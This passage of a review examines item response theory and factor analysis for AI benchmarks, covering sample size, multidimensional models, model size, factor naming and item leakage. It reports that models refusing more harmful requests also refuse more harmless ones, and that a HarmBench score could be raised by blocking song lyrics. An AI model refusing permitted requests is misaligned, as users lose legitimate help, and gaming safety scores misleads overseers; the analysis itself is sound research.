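Publishing items and replies could contaminate future models. The paper says that developers can filter out items they know about, and that testers can delay publication or restrict access. Filtering works only if developers choose to do it, so delay and restricted access are the stronger safeguards. The paper also acknowledges that converting and checking the data takes work, which OpenEval's common format and conversion software are meant to reduce.

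### Too few models, and too many relatives

Benchmarks usually have many items but few models, whereas human exams have thousands of test takers. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, used 12 models to study 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. Their formula has a fourth parameter, feasibility, which is the highest success rate even a very able model can reach. They estimated the parameters with a neural network, which correctly predicted 80 percent of withheld answers, compared with 72 percent for a standard method.

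Zhou and colleagues found that the hardest items rarely had a difficulty above 1, while the best models had abilities well above 3. They also found low feasibility in two science benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and TheoremQA, and blamed vague or underspecified questions.

Twelve answers per item are very little evidence for estimating four parameters. Twelve models can produce only 4,096 patterns of right and wrong answers, so at least 90 percent of the items must share their pattern with another item. A GPQA question that all the strong models fail could be flawed or too hard for them. When Zhou and colleagues refitted the network to random subsets of the items, the new parameters correlated with the originals at 0.74 to 0.95. But they used the same 12 models each time, so the correlations do not show that other models would give similar results.

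They also picked the 1,000 items with the most Fisher information and compared the resulting ranking of the stronger models with a ranking based on human votes. Kendall's tau was 0.90, compared with 0.24 when all the items were used. There were seven models, which form 21 pairs. The selected items put 20 of those pairs in the same order as the human votes, and the full set put 13. When weaker models were included, the selected items matched the human votes on only one more pair than the full set, out of 45. The result is promising, but it needs repeating on models that were not used to choose the items.

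In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) used simulated answers, for which they knew the true parameters, to examine the problem. They covered 18,000 conditions and four estimation methods, including the type of network that Zhou and colleagues used. Classical methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks. Faster methods could give unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few models or the models' abilities were not normally distributed.

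Adding more models helps only if they differ enough from one another. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used 1,000 models from a public leaderboard, but these included only 869 distinct models and 50 combinations of family and size. Item difficulties estimated from two random halves of this sample correlated at 0.99, but this is less reassuring than it seems because both halves contained models from the same families.

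Leaving out whole model families or developers is a better check. OpenEval left out one developer at a time from 122 models tested on 1,000 items of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and the items' difficulty and discrimination stayed fairly stable. This makes item parameters more believable for a benchmark tested on many models, but it doesn't justify estimates from a dozen.

### More than one ability

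The formulas so far give each model a single ability, but a benchmark may require several. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained 47 percent of the variance in the models' abilities on the eight safety benchmarks, while three explained 77 percent. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, a tradeoff that a single safety score would hide.

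Multidimensional item response models estimate several abilities for each AI model and a separate discrimination for each item on each ability. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), applies this approach to 100 models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. The analysis used no information about what the benchmarks were for. It produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety. The table shows how strongly six of the benchmarks correlated with each dimension. It omits the signs of the correlations because the direction of a statistical dimension is arbitrary.

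| Benchmark | Usual purpose | Correlation with reasoning | Correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Reasoning | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| GPQA | Reasoning | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| HarmBench | Safety | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | Safety | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | Safety | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Safety | 0.89 | 0.21 |

The BBQ result matches an earlier finding by Desai and colleagues that this bias benchmark mostly reflects reasoning. In one BBQ question, about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, a model has to keep track of who did what before any stereotype can matter. WMDP questions test for dangerous knowledge, and models score higher for not providing it, so better reasoners scored lower.

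The method can also separate items within one benchmark. HarmBench's ordinary harmful requests, such as writing a phishing email, were closely related to the safety dimension, but its copyright items, such as requests for song lyrics, were much less so. A company could therefore raise its HarmBench score by blocking song lyrics without making its model any safer in other ways.

BenchMIRT's predictions of whether a model would answer a withheld question correctly were right 79 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for predictions based on the model's average score on the benchmark. But the plain average was slightly better for ranking models on withheld questions. Hofmann and colleagues also got worse results with multidimensional models for adaptive testing. Extra dimensions are therefore most useful for finding out what a benchmark measures, and someone who only wants a ranking may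 not need them. All the models in the BenchMIRT study date from March 2025 or earlier, and a different set of benchmarks might produce different dimensions.

### Ability or model size

Larger models tend to do better on almost everything, so a factor that looks like general ability may partly be a stand-in for size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to separate the two with a structured capabilities model:

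ability = w × log(number of parameters) + residual

score = loading × ability + measurement error

Ordinary factor models use only the second equation and ignore size. Scaling laws predict performance from size or computing power. Observational scaling laws, a newer version, extract abilities from benchmark scores but do not account for measurement error.

Kearns fitted the structured model to the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark, after transforming the scores to allow for guessing and an S-shaped curve. In an ordinary factor model of the untransformed scores, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the variation the tasks shared. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent. Kearns concluded that the dominant factor in the ordinary model had been a proxy for model size.

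Another of Kearns's results casts doubt on this explanation. A factor model that used the transformed scores but ignored size gave almost the same split (41, 37 and 14 percent), so the transformation, rather than the information about size, seems to have removed the dominant factor. Including size improved the fit by measures that penalize complexity, but the comparative fit index was slightly better without it (0.984 compared with 0.978).

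Kearns left out one task at a time and used the abilities estimated from the others to predict how the best-performing fifth of models would score on it. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for observational scaling laws and 3.56 for size alone. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and a single task about the order of events accounted for about 70 percent of it. Allowing for both size and measurement error is sensible, but these data do not show that it predicts better than observational scaling laws.

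### Naming a factor

A factor is only a pattern in the answers, and researchers have to decide what to call it. Ai2 calls one of its dimensions safety. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a factor that also included HarmBench and named it refusal strictness, because models that scored high on it were more likely to refuse harmless requests too. A buyer would draw very different conclusions from the two names.

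Evidence from outside the benchmark can help justify a factor's name. The OpenEval researchers found four factors in MMLU-Pro and had GPT-5 suggest a name for each from the 100 items most closely tied to it. They then revised the names by hand, calling one factor formal, quantitative, multi-step modeling and another domain-specific recall and simple reasoning. If these names were right, the quantitative factor should be strongly related to scores on GPQA and Omni-MATH, a benchmark of olympiad mathematics, and the recall factor less so. The results broadly fitted these expectations, but they would also have fitted a narrower name such as "calculation," and the researchers do not treat the evidence as definitive.

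### Leaked items that look easy

Suppose an item has a difficulty of 2 and a discrimination of 1, so a model with an ability of 0 should solve it 12 percent of the time. If the item leaks to every developer and models of that ability now solve it 95 percent of the time, its estimated difficulty will be about −3, and an evaluator cannot tell from the answers whether it leaked or was always easy.

Zhou and colleagues treat an unusually high guessing parameter as a warning of contamination. This is weak evidence by itself, since a question with three absurd options would also have a high guessing parameter. A leak to only a few models is easier to notice because those models solve the leaked items but fail easier ones, a pattern that person-fit statistics can detect. These statistics, like tests of measurement equivalence, do not detect a leak of the whole benchmark.

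Adaptive testing makes it more important to keep items secret. One leaked item matters more in a test of 10 items than in a test of 500, and the software will keep choosing the same highly informative items for models of similar ability. Testers can replace those items, but they must first run many models on the new ones to estimate their difficulty, and each run on a company's servers exposes the items again.
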